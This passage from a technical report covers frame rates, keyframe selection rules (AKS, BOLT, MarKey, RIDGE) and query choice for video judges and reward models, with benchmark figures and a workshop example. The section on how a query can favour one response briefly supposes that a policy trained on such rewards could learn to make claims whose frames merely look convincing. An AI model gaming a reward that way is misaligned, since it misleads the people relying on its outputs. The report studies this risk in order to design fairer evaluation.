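| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 32.5 | 27.1 | 24.1 |
| | 5 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 24.8 |
| | 16 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 38.6 | 23.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| | 5 | 29.6 | 18.4 | 37.7 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| | 16 | 27.4 | 19.7 | 37.7 | 29.4 | 27.1 |

Both Gemini models gained about ten points between 1 and 5 frames per second, including nine or ten on counting, and little or nothing above 5. Higher frame rates did not improve Qwen3.5-27B's counting. Results on the noticing task, which is the closest to a rare-event claim, are erratic, but the task has only 135 questions, so a change of a few points could be chance.

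Part of the plateau for the Qwen models comes from a cap of 128 frames per video at the higher rates. A video reaches that cap after 25.6 seconds at 5 frames per second and after 8 seconds at 16. About half the videos hit the cap at the highest rate, and any video longer than 25.6 seconds supplied practically the same 128 frames at all three higher rates. The one-frame-per-second runs had a lower cap of 64 frames, so they differ from the higher-rate runs in both frame rate and cap.

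Liu and colleagues avoided this complication by comparing 1 and 8 frames per second on short videos that never reached a cap. At the higher rate, GPT-5.4 improved by 14.7 points, Qwen3.6-27B by 7.5, Gemma-4-31B by 6.0 and Qwen3.5-27B by 0.5, while InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5. Whether a higher rate helps, and by how much, depends on the model, so the rate has to be tested on the specific judge being used.

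### Enough frames and still a wrong answer

To find out whether missing evidence caused the errors, two annotators checked the frames for the 300 questions with timed events. They judged whether the frames clearly showed each of the 609 events and were together enough to answer the question. A frame taken during an event didn't automatically count as showing it, because the frame might miss the direction of a movement or one of several repetitions.

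At 1 frame per second, the frames clearly showed 41.7% to 44.3% of the events, depending on the model's input settings. At 8 frames per second, they showed 90.0% to 97.4%. The share of questions with sufficient evidence rose more steeply, because answering many of them requires seeing several events.

| Model | Questions with sufficient frames, 1 → 8 per second (of 300) | Accuracy on those questions at 8 per second | Accuracy on all 300, 1 → 8 per second |
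|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 → 253 | 35.6% | 22.3% → 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69 → 291 | 27.8% | 26.0% → 27.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69 → 291 | 31.6% | 24.7% → 30.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69 → 278 | 25.5% | 20.3% → 25.3% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 69 → 278 | 21.2% | 22.0% → 20.7% |

At 1 frame per second, Qwen3.6-27B made 226 errors, 47 of them with sufficient frames. At 8 frames per second, it made 208 errors, 199 of them with sufficient frames. The extra frames supplied nearly all the missing evidence, but the model still got most of those questions wrong.

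The annotators knew the reference answer when they judged the frames, which may have made them generous. People also missed about one question in six with the full video. Neither comes close to explaining the models' error rates of 64% to 79%. A judge may do better than these models because checking a stated answer can be easier than producing one, but Liu and colleagues didn't test judges.

At one frame per second, the models also correctly answered 20% to 24% of the questions for which annotators found no relevant evidence in the frames, so overall accuracy understates how much evidence is missing at low rates.

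### Frame order and stutter

Reward models for generated video also have trouble with time, even when every relevant frame is present. *IsoVRBench* tests them by making one change to a clip and checking whether the model scores the original higher. In one test, it cuts a 5.1-second clip into six pieces and reorders them so that none stays in place. In another, it keeps 8 to 12 frames and holds each until the next, which makes the motion stutter. Each test has 1,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The results are only indirect evidence about models that judge text responses.

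People picked the original on all 45 of the shuffled pairs they rated and on 93% of the stuttering ones. The best of nine reward models, VideoReward, scored 60.8% and 71.6%. Six of the nine were at or below chance on the shuffled clips, although some lost points by giving both clips the same score. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, general models prompted to act as judges, scored 58.9% and 57.1%.

The models receive different numbers of frames by default, so *IsoVRBench* also varied the count within each model, from 4 to 48. On stuttering clips, VideoReward gained 24.6 points between four frames and its best setting, GPT-4.1 gained 18.9, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16.2. The spacing between sampled frames explains these gains. Each held image lasts roughly half a second. Four frames are 1.3 seconds apart, so they rarely include the same held image twice, while 32 frames show each held image about three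 or four times in a row.

On the shuffled clips, extra frames mostly didn't help. VideoReward improved by 16.9 points, to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B lost more than 6 points each. Going from four frames to the largest possible count raised the average across all eleven models by 1.5 points. Most of the models didn't benefit, even though eight evenly spaced frames include at least one from every piece of the clip and a higher count should make the jumps between pieces easier to spot.

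Two models trained on pairs made in the same way, with clips sampled at 2 frames per second, did much better, reaching 84.9% and 89.5% on shuffled clips from new prompts. They were trained on this same kind of shuffling, so the result may not carry over to other ordering problems, but it shows that about ten frames from a five-second clip contain enough information for the task.

Question-answering models make some use of frame order. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames of their videos, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting fell from 21.4% to 11.0%, while its accuracy on noticing events hardly changed. This makes sense because one frame may show that something happened, but a model needs to know the order of the frames to count repetitions.

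### Counting repetitions between frames

Repeated actions create a problem that a few extra frames won't solve. Suppose a movement repeats $f$ times per second and the sampler takes $r$ frames per second. By frame number $j$, the movement has gone through $fj/r$ cycles. A frame shows only the position within the current cycle, which is the fractional part of that number. If the movement were faster by exactly $r$ cycles per second, the number of cycles would be

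$$\frac{(f+r)j}{r} = \frac{fj}{r} + j.$$

Since $j$ is a whole number, both speeds give the same fractional part and therefore the same hand position in every frame, so the two speeds can't be distinguished from the frames.

The worker in the workshop example happens to knock twice a second, so at 2 frames per second every frame catches the hand at the same point of its swing, and the hand appears to be still. At 4 frames per second, the two frames per knock can both land halfway through the swing, one on the way up and one on the way down, so the hand can still appear motionless. To avoid this, a judge needs a rate above 4 frames per second, and preferably well above, because real knocks are not perfectly regular.

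The video file often still contains the motion that sampling misses. To save space, a codec (the software that compresses the video) stores many blocks of a frame as a reference to a similar block in another frame, along with how far the block has shifted. These shifts, called motion vectors, cover the moments between the sampled frames. *Counting Beyond Frames* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) uses them to help a vision-language model count.

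CoDiCount converts the motion vectors into velocities, subtracts the typical motion across the image to compensate for camera movement, and averages what remains within each cell of a grid. It then replaces ordinary time with accumulated movement, a number $s$ that runs from 0 to 1. Pauses add nothing to $s$, and a slow repetition adds as much to $s$ as a fast one of the same size.

To test a candidate count $n$, the method takes the direction $\theta$ of each movement and turns it back by $n$ full rotations over the course of the video:

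$$\phi = \theta - 2\pi n s.$$

The method also tries rotating in the opposite direction. For a hand that moves up and down five times, turning back by five rotations brings the upward and downward movements into the same half of the circle, while a wrong count usually leaves them scattered. The method gives a count a higher score when the directions are better organised, and uses these scores to adjust the model's probabilities for each numerical answer.

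Li and colleagues tested this on diffusion vision-language models, which fill in the parts of an answer over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Without further training, accuracy on MotionBench rose from 23.0% to 57.5% for Dream-VL and from 23.2% to 55.2% for LaViDa. The full version for Dream-VL also adds image patches from between the sampled frames, so its gain doesn't come from the count scores alone.

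These models answer questions, so the method would need some adaptation for a judge. A discriminative judge doesn't write a number that the scores could adjust, so the motion evidence might have to enter its prompt as text. The method also has to be applied to the right stretch of video, because across the full ten minutes the worker's other movements would obscure the two and a half seconds of knocking. Motion vectors are imperfect evidence because the codec selects them to save space, so a vector may point to a block that merely looks similar.

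### Choosing a rate from the shortest event

The choice of rate starts with the shortest event, or the shortest gap between events, that a claim depends on. If it lasts $d$ seconds and the judge needs $m$ frames from it, a rate of

$$r = \frac{m}{d}$$

guarantees them regardless of timing. For a repeated action, $d$ is the length of one cycle and $m$ has to be more than two. Multiplying the rate by the length of the video gives the frame budget. The table does this for the workshop, using 98 visual tokens per frame, as in the training of VideoDRM and VideoGRM.

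| Claim | What sets the rate | Frames per second | Frames for ten minutes | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard was closed before the saw started | Two seconds between the two events | 0.5 | 300 | 29,400 |
| The warning light never flashed | A half-second flash | 2 | 1,200 | 117,600 |
| The worker knocked five times | A half-second cycle | more than 4 | more than 2,400 | more than 235,200 |

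Checking the order claim takes 300 frames, which just fit into the 32,000-token context that the two judges had in training but are well above their usual cap of 180 frames. Checking the rare-event claim requires a much longer context. The frames for the count claim come close to Qwen3-VL's limit of 256,000 tokens at the minimum frame rate and far exceed it at a safer 8 frames per second. If an earlier step had already located the knocking, 20 frames would be enough.

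Nobody knows the shortest event in advance, so the choice of frame rate depends on which events are most important to capture. As a rough guide, sampling at 1 frame per second guarantees a frame in only about 12% of Liu and colleagues' deliberately brief events, and 2 frames per second guarantees one in about 52%.

When the required number of frames doesn't fit, one option is to cut the video into windows and judge each separately. At 2 frames per second, seven windows of up to 90 seconds cover the workshop video with at most 180 frames each. This suits the claim that the warning light never flashed, which is true if the light didn't flash in any window. But if the judge wrongly reports a flash in 3% of windows, and its errors are independent, it will reject a true claim about the whole video 19% of the time. Windows are less suitable for claims about the order of two events, because the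 events may fall into different windows.

The arithmetic guarantees only that the sample includes the necessary frames, so the next step is to test the judge at about half and double the chosen rate on the same labelled responses. The resolution should stay fixed, because a loss of detail could hide a gain from better timing. Claims about order, counts and rare events need separate scores, since the best rate for one may be useless for another.

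The score also has to measure the judge, so the main score in *WorldReasonBench*, which grades video generators, would be unsuitable. A vision-language model answers several questions about each generated video, sampled at 4 frames per second, and a separate language model marks the answers. The score is $A^{0.8}D^{0.2}$, where $A$ is the share of correct answers and $D$ is the average accuracy on questions about event order and about causes. If this score rose with the frame rate, the vision-language model might be detecting events it had previously missed, or it might be treating bad videos more leniently. Agreement with human labels can separate these possibilities, and *WorldReasonBench* includes about 6,000 pairs of videos ranked by trained annotators that could be used to measure it.

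### Signs that more frames have stopped helping

The clearest sign that more frames would add little evidence is that people can already decide the claims from the sampled frames, while the judge's accuracy stays flat as the frame count rises. Effort is then better spent on a different model or further training. This check takes some human labour, but a few dozen claims should be enough to reveal a large gap between people and the judge.

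Accuracy may also fall as the frame budget grows, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on safety and for GPT-4.1 on shuffled clips. Average accuracy can hide this drop if other categories improve. If accuracy doesn't change at all, it's worth checking whether the input changed, because raising the nominal frame rate has almost no effect once a video reaches the cap.

Some reward models fail when given too many frames. In the frame-count test of *IsoVRBench*, VideoReward ran out of memory at 48 frames on an 80 GB GPU. With more than 16 frames, VideoScore2 failed to finish its verdict on half the clips because it kept repeating the same closing tag. For LiFT, more than 16 frames pushed the prompt out of the context, and the model then gave every clip the top score. If this happened during training, every response would get the top score and no error message would appear.

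## Query-aware keyframe selection: how frames are scored and chosen

When the frames needed to check a claim don't fit into the budget, a selector can choose frames from the parts of the video relevant to the query instead of spacing them evenly. Researchers have developed query-aware selectors for question-answering models, so the accuracy figures below are for those models, not for judges. The query in these tests is the user's question, but a judge could also search with the responses it is evaluating.

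### From candidate frames to keyframes

Most selectors start by sampling candidate frames at a fixed rate, usually one per second. An image-text model then scores how well each candidate matches the query. CLIP, a common choice, turns the image and the text into two vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them. A selection rule picks as many frames as the budget allows, and the answering model receives them in time order.

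The candidate rate limits what the selector can find. At one frame per second, the workshop video gives 600 candidates. At least one always falls in the two seconds between the guard coming down and the blade starting, so a frame that settles their order is available. A half-second flash of the warning light falls between two candidates half the time. The burst of knocking gets two or three candidates, but counting the knocks takes at least ten frames. No selection rule can recover what the candidates miss, and Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own selector in *RIDGE*.

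In *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*, Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) varied how often they took candidate frames from the videos in LongVideoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos up to an hour long. With 64 selected frames, the open model LLaVA-Video-7B scored 62.7% when there was one candidate per second and 60.1% when there was one every ten seconds, compared with 58.9% for uniform sampling. Since selection still helped with candidates ten seconds apart, many of the questions must concern scenes that last a while. Gains on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that selection finds events lasting half a second.

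### Adaptive Keyframe Sampling

Adaptive Keyframe Sampling (AKS), the method that Tang and colleagues proposed, balances relevance against coverage of the timeline. For a query $Q$ and a budget of $M$ frames, it looks for the set of frames $I$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t \in I} s(Q, F_t) + \lambda\, c(I),$$

where $s(Q, F_t)$ is the score of frame $t$, $c(I)$ measures coverage, and $\lambda$ sets how much coverage counts. To compute coverage, the method cuts the timeline in half and subtracts the difference between the numbers of selected frames in the two halves. It repeats this within each half, down to a chosen depth. Coverage is highest when the frames are evenly spread and falls as they bunch together.

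If $\lambda = 0$, only relevance counts, and the best choice is the $M$ highest-scoring frames. Tang and colleagues call this rule TOP. If $\lambda$ is enormous, coverage has to be perfect, so the BIN rule takes the highest-scoring frame from each time bin. (If there are more bins than frames in the budget, it keeps the best of these winners.)

The adaptive rule, ADA, switches between the two. It compares the average of the $M$ highest scores with the average of all scores. A large difference suggests that the relevant material stands out, so ADA takes the top $M$ frames. If the difference is below a threshold, ADA splits the timeline in half, gives each half an equal share of the budget, and repeats the test in each.

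When all scores are equal, BIN becomes uniform sampling. Any $M$ frames then have the same total relevance, so only coverage matters, and coverage is best with one frame in each equal bin. A fixed tie-break within each bin, such as taking the first frame, gives evenly spaced frames. This is exact when the budget is a power of two. TOP does not become uniform sampling, and software that breaks ties by position might return the first $M$ frames of the video. ADA reaches even spacing only if its settings let it keep splitting until each bin gets a single frame.

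The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-Video-7B with 64 frames on LongVideoBench and on Video-MME, another multiple-choice benchmark with videos of up to an hour.

| Benchmark | Uniform | TOP | BIN | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 58.9% | 62.4% | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| Video-MME | 64.4% | 63.7% | 65.2% | 65.3% |

TOP does well on LongVideoBench because many of its questions concern one moment. It scores slightly below uniform sampling on Video-MME, which has more questions that draw on several moments, such as how many times something happens. *QCA* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the same small deficit on Video-MME with two newer models.

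ADA beats the better of the two simple rules by only 0.3 and 0.1 points, and it needs different settings for each benchmark. The threshold and depth that worked best on LongVideoBench gave 64.0% on Video-MME, below uniform sampling. A user who doesn't know the question type in advance can't count on getting the best figure in each row.

### Sampling in proportion to relevance, and avoiding repetition

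BOLT, another selector from 2025, has no bins or thresholds. It uses inverse transform sampling, which gives relevant stretches of video more frames without ignoring the rest. Li, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *KFS-Bench*, describe how it turns each score into a weight:

$$w_t = \left(\frac{s_t - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

BOLT keeps a running total of the weights across the video and picks frames at equal steps of that total. The total rises faster in relevant parts of the video, so BOLT picks more frames there. A large $\alpha$ concentrates the frames on the highest scores, and a small one spreads them out. If all scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, so the software has to handle that case separately, for example by sampling uniformly.

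Unlike AKS and BOLT, MDP3 checks whether the chosen frames look alike. It selects frames in sequence and weighs relevance to the query against diversity, so that the selection contains fewer near-duplicates.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MarKey*, use a simpler rule of this type. Their selector adds one frame at a time, always the one with the highest value of

$$0.7\,r + 0.2\,\kappa - 0.1\,\rho.$$

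Here $r$ is the frame's similarity to the query, and $\rho$ is its highest similarity to any recently selected frame. The term $\kappa$ measures how much better the selection represents up to 648 reference frames from across the video when the frame is added.

QCA, the selector from Peng and colleagues, divides the video into 12 segments and gives more frames to segments that match the query or look unusual. In each segment, it first takes the frame that best matches the query. It then adds the frames that differ most from those already chosen, considering only frames whose relevance score is at least 70% of the best match's.

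### Ten scored frames and a budget of three

Suppose a response claims that the saw's guard was open on two separate occasions, and a short clip gives ten candidate frames. The guard is open in frames 4 to 6 and again in frame 8. An image-text model gives these scores:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

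With room for three frames, the rules choose as follows.

| Rule | Frames chosen | Occasions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2, 5, 9 | one |
| TOP | 4, 5, 6 | one |
| BIN | 4, 6, 8 | both |
| ADA, threshold 0.3 | 4, 5, 6 | one |
| ADA, threshold 0.5 | 4, 6, 8 | both |
| BOLT, $\alpha = 1$ | 4, 5, 8 | both |
| BOLT, $\alpha = 3$ | 4, 5, 6 | one |
| Relevance minus visual similarity | 3, 4, 9 | one |

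BIN splits the timeline twice, into bins of frames 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 8–10. The top-scoring frame from each bin scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively, and BIN keeps the best three of these frames.

For ADA, the top three scores average 0.80 and all ten average 0.39, a difference of 0.41. The rule therefore takes the top three frames if the threshold is 0.3, but splits the timeline if it is 0.5. Three frames don't divide evenly between the two halves, so the table is based on the assumption that the second half gets the extra one.

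For BOLT with $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 0.875, 0.75, 0, 0.625, 0.125 and 0, which sum to 3.625. Splitting this total into three equal parts gives midpoints of 0.60, 1.81 and 3.02, which the running total passes at frames 4, 5 and 8.

In the last row, each frame's score is reduced by its similarity to the most similar frame already chosen. Suppose any two frames with an open guard have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs 0.2. After frame 4 is chosen, the adjusted scores are 0.1 for frame 3, −0.1 for frame 5 and −0.3 for frame 8. A smaller penalty brings back frames 5 and 6 but never frame 8, which is just as similar to frame 4 and has a lower score. A penalty on visual similarity doesn't use time, so it treats a second occurrence the same as another view of the first.

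Even the rules that catch both occasions don't select enough evidence to count them. Frames 4, 6 and 8 all show an open guard, so a judge can't tell whether it opened twice or stayed open. Frame 7, where the guard is closed, would settle this, but it has one of the lowest scores because it doesn't match the query. To count events, a judge needs to see what separates them, which a relevance score doesn't measure.

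### What selection adds to accuracy

Selection helps most when the answer lies in a short segment that looks different from everything around it. Yao, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *K-FRAMES* with a benchmark's needle questions, which concern a short segment inserted into a longer, unrelated video. Their selector, K-frames, is a small vision-language model that examines 256 evenly spaced frames and predicts which clips matter for the question. The software then samples frames from those clips. Training began with labelled clips and ended with reinforcement learning, where the reward depended on how strongly a fixed answering model favoured the correct answer.

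With eight frames, K-frames raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on needle questions from 58.6% to 77.5%. Uniform sampling reached only 67.7%, even with 64 frames. Average accuracy across all tasks in the same benchmark rose much less, from 53.9% to 60.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's needle score rose from 43.4% to 71.6%, though from an unusually low base.

An inserted segment is easier to spot than most rare events. A flash of the warning light changes a few pixels in an otherwise unchanged scene, so K-frames' gain on needle-in-a-haystack tests may not extend to detecting the flash.

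The gain over uniform sampling shrinks with larger frame budgets but doesn't disappear. On LongVideoBench, Shi and colleagues measured gains of 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B at 32 frames, and 3.81 and 4.20 points at 128 frames.

Video length makes more difference. With 32 frames and Qwen3-VL-8B, MarKey added 7.8 points on videos longer than 20 minutes and 6.3 points on those between 3 and 20 minutes. On videos under three minutes, uniform sampling scored 74.8%, and all six selectors that Shi and colleagues tested scored lower, at 70.4% to 74.5%. This matters for VURB, the benchmark for judges, because many of its videos are short.

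Comparisons between selectors deserve less trust than comparisons with uniform sampling. Three groups tested AKS and BOLT on LongVideoBench with the same answering model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the same budget of 32 frames:

| Tested by | Uniform | AKS | BOLT | The group's own selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 57.2% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | 58.9% | 63.2% | 60.0% | 65.4% |
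| Shi and colleagues | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 63.9% |

AKS gained 4.3 points in two of the tests and nothing in the third, while BOLT gained between 0.7 and 4.7 points. Each group's selector scored highest in its own test. Different settings probably explain part of the spread, since Li and colleagues used a different $\alpha$ for each benchmark while Xu and colleagues kept every method's defaults. MDP3, which only Xu and colleagues included, scored 60.0% in their test.

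The image-text model matters too. When Xu and colleagues replaced BLIP with CLIP in their selector, its score on LongVideoBench fell from 65.4% to 62.0%. This drop is larger than the gap between many of the selectors, so it would make sense to try a different scoring model before designing a new selection rule.

### Questions that need several scenes

A correct answer doesn't prove that the selector found the right frames, because the model may have guessed. For KFS-Bench, Li and colleagues had annotators mark every scene needed to answer 2,179 questions from LongVideoBench and Video-MME. About 72% of the questions need one scene. The rest need an average of 2.5 scenes on LongVideoBench and 3.4 on Video-MME.

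The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 32 frames. "Clustering" groups frames by appearance and samples across the groups without using the question. Li and colleagues' selector, ASCS, combines clustering with BOLT's method and relies more on relevance when the scores have clear peaks.

| Selector | Video-MME, one scene | Video-MME, several scenes | LongVideoBench, one scene | LongVideoBench, several scenes |
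|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 63.7% | 46.0% | 59.5% | 51.2% |
| Clustering | 64.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 54.2% |
| AKS | 66.4% | 47.8% | 65.2% | 51.2% |
| BOLT | 64.5% | 50.4% | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| ASCS | 68.1% | 49.3% | 67.7% | 52.4% |

On LongVideoBench, AKS and BOLT gained about six points on questions that need one scene and almost nothing on questions that need several. Clustering did best on the multi-scene questions, even though it selects frames without using the question. The pattern is less clear on Video-MME, where BOLT gained more on multi-scene questions.

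With 64 frames, AKS beat uniform sampling on single-scene questions in all six combinations of benchmark and answering model, but did worse on multi-scene questions in five of the six. Most of these deficits are only one to three points on about 300 questions, and the three answering models were tested on the same questions, so the six comparisons aren't independent. The pattern still fits how AKS works, because frames used for the strongest match are no longer available for the others.

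Li and colleagues also tested InternVL3-8B on sets of Video-MME frames in which they controlled the share of relevant frames and the share of needed scenes covered. With no relevant frames, the model still got 53.8% right. It scored 67.3% when every frame was relevant but the target for scene coverage was only 20%, and 66.9% when every needed scene appeared but only 20% of the frames were relevant. With both at 100%, it scored 73.2%. A selector therefore has to find relevant frames without taking them all from the same scene.

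On LongVideoBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.6% when given oracle evidence, in this case frames taken only from the annotated scenes, which are known to contain the deciding moments. With the best selector, it scored about 64% using 64 frames. Finding the right scenes is still a large part of the problem for this model and benchmark.

KFS-Bench also scores the selected frames directly, without an answering model. Its score combines the share of selected frames that fall inside the annotated scenes, the share of scenes that get enough frames, and how evenly the frames are divided among the scenes. A perfect selection would score 1. With 64 frames on LongVideoBench, uniform sampling scored 0.14, AKS 0.24, BOLT 0.26 and ASCS 0.27. All four selections are far from matching the annotated scenes, though a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that 27% of the frames were right, because complete misses lower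 the score sharply.

Higher scores on this measure usually coincide with better answers, but less reliably for questions with several scenes. On those questions in Video-MME, AKS matched the annotations better than uniform sampling did at 64 frames, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered fewer questions correctly with AKS's frames.

### Claims about order

An image-text model scores each frame on its own, so it can't detect that one event came before another. Selecting frames to check a claim about the order of events should therefore work only when the text names something visible. Li and colleagues give the example "Which of the following scene sequences is correct?", which describes nothing that a frame could match. They report that existing selectors often do worse than uniform sampling on such questions.

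On NExT-QA, a benchmark about everyday activities, MarKey's two largest gains for Qwen3-VL-8B were on questions about what happened after a named event (3.35 points) and before one (3.23 points), compared with 1.3 points overall. A likely reason is that these questions name one event, so the selector only has to find it and keep some of the surrounding video. The answering model receives those frames in time order, so it can work out what came before or after.

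Choosing frames is harder for the workshop claim that the guard was closed before the saw started. The claim mentions the guard and the saw, but a fixed camera shows both in nearly every frame, so the frames may all score about the same. The frame needed to check the claim shows a closed guard and a still blade, and it may match the words "saw started" less well than a frame full of flying sawdust.

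RIDGE, the selector from Xu and colleagues, is designed to catch such moments by using the shape of the score curve as well as its height. It reserves frames for the rise before a peak and the fall after it, which could preserve the lead-up to the saw starting. Removing this feature lowered accuracy on LongVideoBench by 1.1 points, or about 15 of 1,337 questions. The idea is plausible for claims about order, but such a small difference on a mixed set of questions is weak evidence that it helps with them.

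### Claims about counts

Diversity rules help with counting when the things to count look different. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the national flags that appear in a video. The model answered three with frames from AKS and correctly answered four with frames from MarKey. A penalty on similar frames works well here because a frame with a new flag looks different from the earlier ones. If the task were to count five identical knocks, the penalty would treat the later ones as repeats.

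The published results don't show how often this happens. MarKey improved accuracy on all eight types of question in NExT-QA, including counting, but the gain on counting was smaller than the gains on questions about next and previous events. The counting category combines counting objects with counting repetitions of an action, so accuracy on repetitions could have fallen while accuracy on objects rose.

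No rule that picks from one candidate per second can work for the knocks. BIN would also spread its 64 frames over the whole ten minutes, leaving at most one or two for the burst. It is better to use selection to find the knocking, then sample that stretch densely from the original video. Selectors that predict clips, such as K-frames, suit this better than those that return isolated frames.

### Claims about rare or absent events

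The selection rules compare frames with each other, so they return a full set of frames even when the event in the query never happened. BOLT rescales the scores so that the best frame gets 1 even if it matches badly. When RIDGE finds no peak, it treats the highest-scoring frame as the centre of an event. If a warning light never flashed, a search for a flash might therefore give the judge the frames in which a reflection on the light looks most like one, and the judge might reject the true claim that the light never flashed.

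Query-aware selection can be much better than uniform sampling at catching a flash, but only if the scoring model detects it. Suppose, as before, that a video is equally likely to contain one half-second flash or none. If there is a flash, taking one candidate frame per second catches it half the time. If the scoring model always ranks that frame among the top 64, then finding that all 64 selected frames are dark lowers the probability of a flash from 50% to 33%. If the model can't detect the flash and ranks the frame at random, the probability falls only to about 49%, the same as with uniform sampling.

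The scoring model may well perform near the bad end of that range on a tiny light, and smoothing the scores makes the problem worse. RIDGE smooths its curve with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is two frames, so a single-frame peak keeps only about a fifth of its height. This removes noise, but it also flattens a half-second flash, which looks just like noise at one frame per second.

Some of the selected frames can be evenly spaced as a safeguard. K-frames has a hybrid mode that samples densely from the predicted clips and sparsely from the rest of the video. Yao and colleagues used this mode at 32 and 64 frames. The sparse frames again limit how long an event the judge can miss, but there are so few of them that it can still miss fairly long events. To find out how far to trust a selector when checking that something "never flashed", developers would have to add known flashes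 to similar footage and count how often the selected frames include them.

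## Retrieving evidence for a judge: which query to use and what it gains

A judge can search a video using the responses as well as the user's question, whereas a question-answering model has only the question. The responses often name the moments that need checking. For example, a request to describe a workshop video doesn't point to any particular moment, but if a response mentions a warning light, the selector can look for it. However, frames chosen to suit one response can make its rival look unsupported.

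### Four possible queries

The simplest query is the question itself. The software searches once, and the judge evaluates every response against the same frames. This works for "Did the warning light flash?" but not for "Describe what the worker does", which matches almost every frame equally well.

Searching with each claim in a response is more precise than searching with a general question. For example, searching for "The worker knocked five times" finds the frames that show the knocking, which a general question would probably miss. However, another model has to split the response into claims first, and each claim takes a share of the frame budget. This search also can't find events that neither response mentions, such as the worker briefly lifting the guard during a cut.

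The selector can also pool the claims from both responses and give the judge one set of frames. A pairwise judge can save frames by ignoring claims the responses agree on, since these don't help it choose, but a pointwise judge has to check every claim.

Finally, the selector can search for a claim and its opposite to find evidence for and against the claim. The opposite has to describe something visible in a frame. "The warning light flashed" and "the warning light never flashed" will probably retrieve similar frames, because both mention the light and no single frame can show "never". For the order claim, "blade turning with the guard up" describes a frame that would refute it. The count claim has no useful opposite, since any number other than five would refute it.

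| Query | What the selector might search for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "Describe what the worker does" | May not point to any moment |
| One response's claims | "The guard was closed before the saw started" | Can favour that response |
| Both responses' claims, pooled | The same claim, plus the rival's "The saw started before the guard was closed" | Leaves fewer frames for each claim |
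| A claim and its opposite | "Guard down, blade still" and "guard up, blade turning" | Needs a visible opposite |

*PlaylistEval* tested the question as a query for judges. The case for the other three queries rests on reasoning about how selectors work, and their effect on a judge's verdicts still needs to be measured. Running several searches adds little time, since the benchmark's main retriever took about 13 milliseconds per query once the videos were indexed. The number of frames a judge can read is a much tighter limit.

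### How a query can favour one response

Suppose two responses about the workshop are both accurate. One says the guard was closed before the saw started, and the other says the worker knocked five times. If the selector searches only with the claim about the guard, it returns frames from around when the saw started. The judge can confirm that claim but sees no knocking. If it is prompted to treat anything the frames don't show as unsupported, it will prefer the response about the guard. Searching only with the claim about knocking would reverse the verdict, even though the video and the responses are the same.

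The size of this bias is easy to estimate. Let $h$ be the chance that the frames confirm a true claim that the selector searched for, and $u$ the chance that they confirm one it didn't search for. If the two chances are independent, the frames support only the searched-for response with probability $h(1-u)$ and only its rival with probability $u(1-h)$. The difference is

$$h(1-u) - u(1-h) = h - u.$$

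With invented values of $h = 0.8$ and $u = 0.2$, the frames support only the searched-for response in 64% of comparisons and only its rival in 4%. In the remaining 32%, they support both or neither. A better selector raises $h$, which worsens the bias.

Giving each response its own frames doesn't solve the problem, because a pointwise judge would then score each response on different evidence. The gap between two scores would partly reflect how easy it was to find evidence for each claim. False claims could benefit, since a response that describes a nonexistent flash gets the frames that look most like one. If the scores serve as training rewards, the policy could learn to make claims whose best-matching frames look convincing.

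The judge should therefore see the same frames for both responses, and the search for those frames should draw on both. If every claim gets the same number of frames, a response with twelve claims gets four times as many as a response with three, so it is fairer to divide the frames equally between the points in dispute. When a judge scores a group of responses to one question, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, it makes sense to pool the claims from all of them.

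With a budget of 64 frames for the workshop video, a reasonable starting point would be 16 evenly spaced frames and 16 for each of the three disputed claims. The evenly spaced frames, one every 37.5 seconds, give the judge some chance of noticing things that neither response mentions. If the selector finds the knocking, 16 frames over 2.5 seconds give 6.4 frames per second, above the minimum of 4 needed to count the knocks.

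### What retrieval by question gained in PlaylistEval

*PlaylistEval*, released in September 2026, measured the gain from searching with the question. It covers seven domains, including lectures, television drama and podcasts, with about 100 hours of video in each. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given two segments of up to 30 minutes and wrote a question that requires both, along with an accurate answer. It then rewrote the answer four times with increasingly serious visual errors, such as wrong colours, positions, gestures or on-screen text. Any two of the five answers can form a pair, and the more accurate one counts as better. Human raters checked 152 of the 630 pairs in the final set, and 93.0% of their ratings agreed with the intended preference.

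The instructions for writing the wrong answers ruled out changes to the order of events and to numerical claims, because a transcript might reveal them. The results therefore concern how things looked and are weak evidence about claims of order or number, such as that the guard was closed first or that the worker knocked five times.

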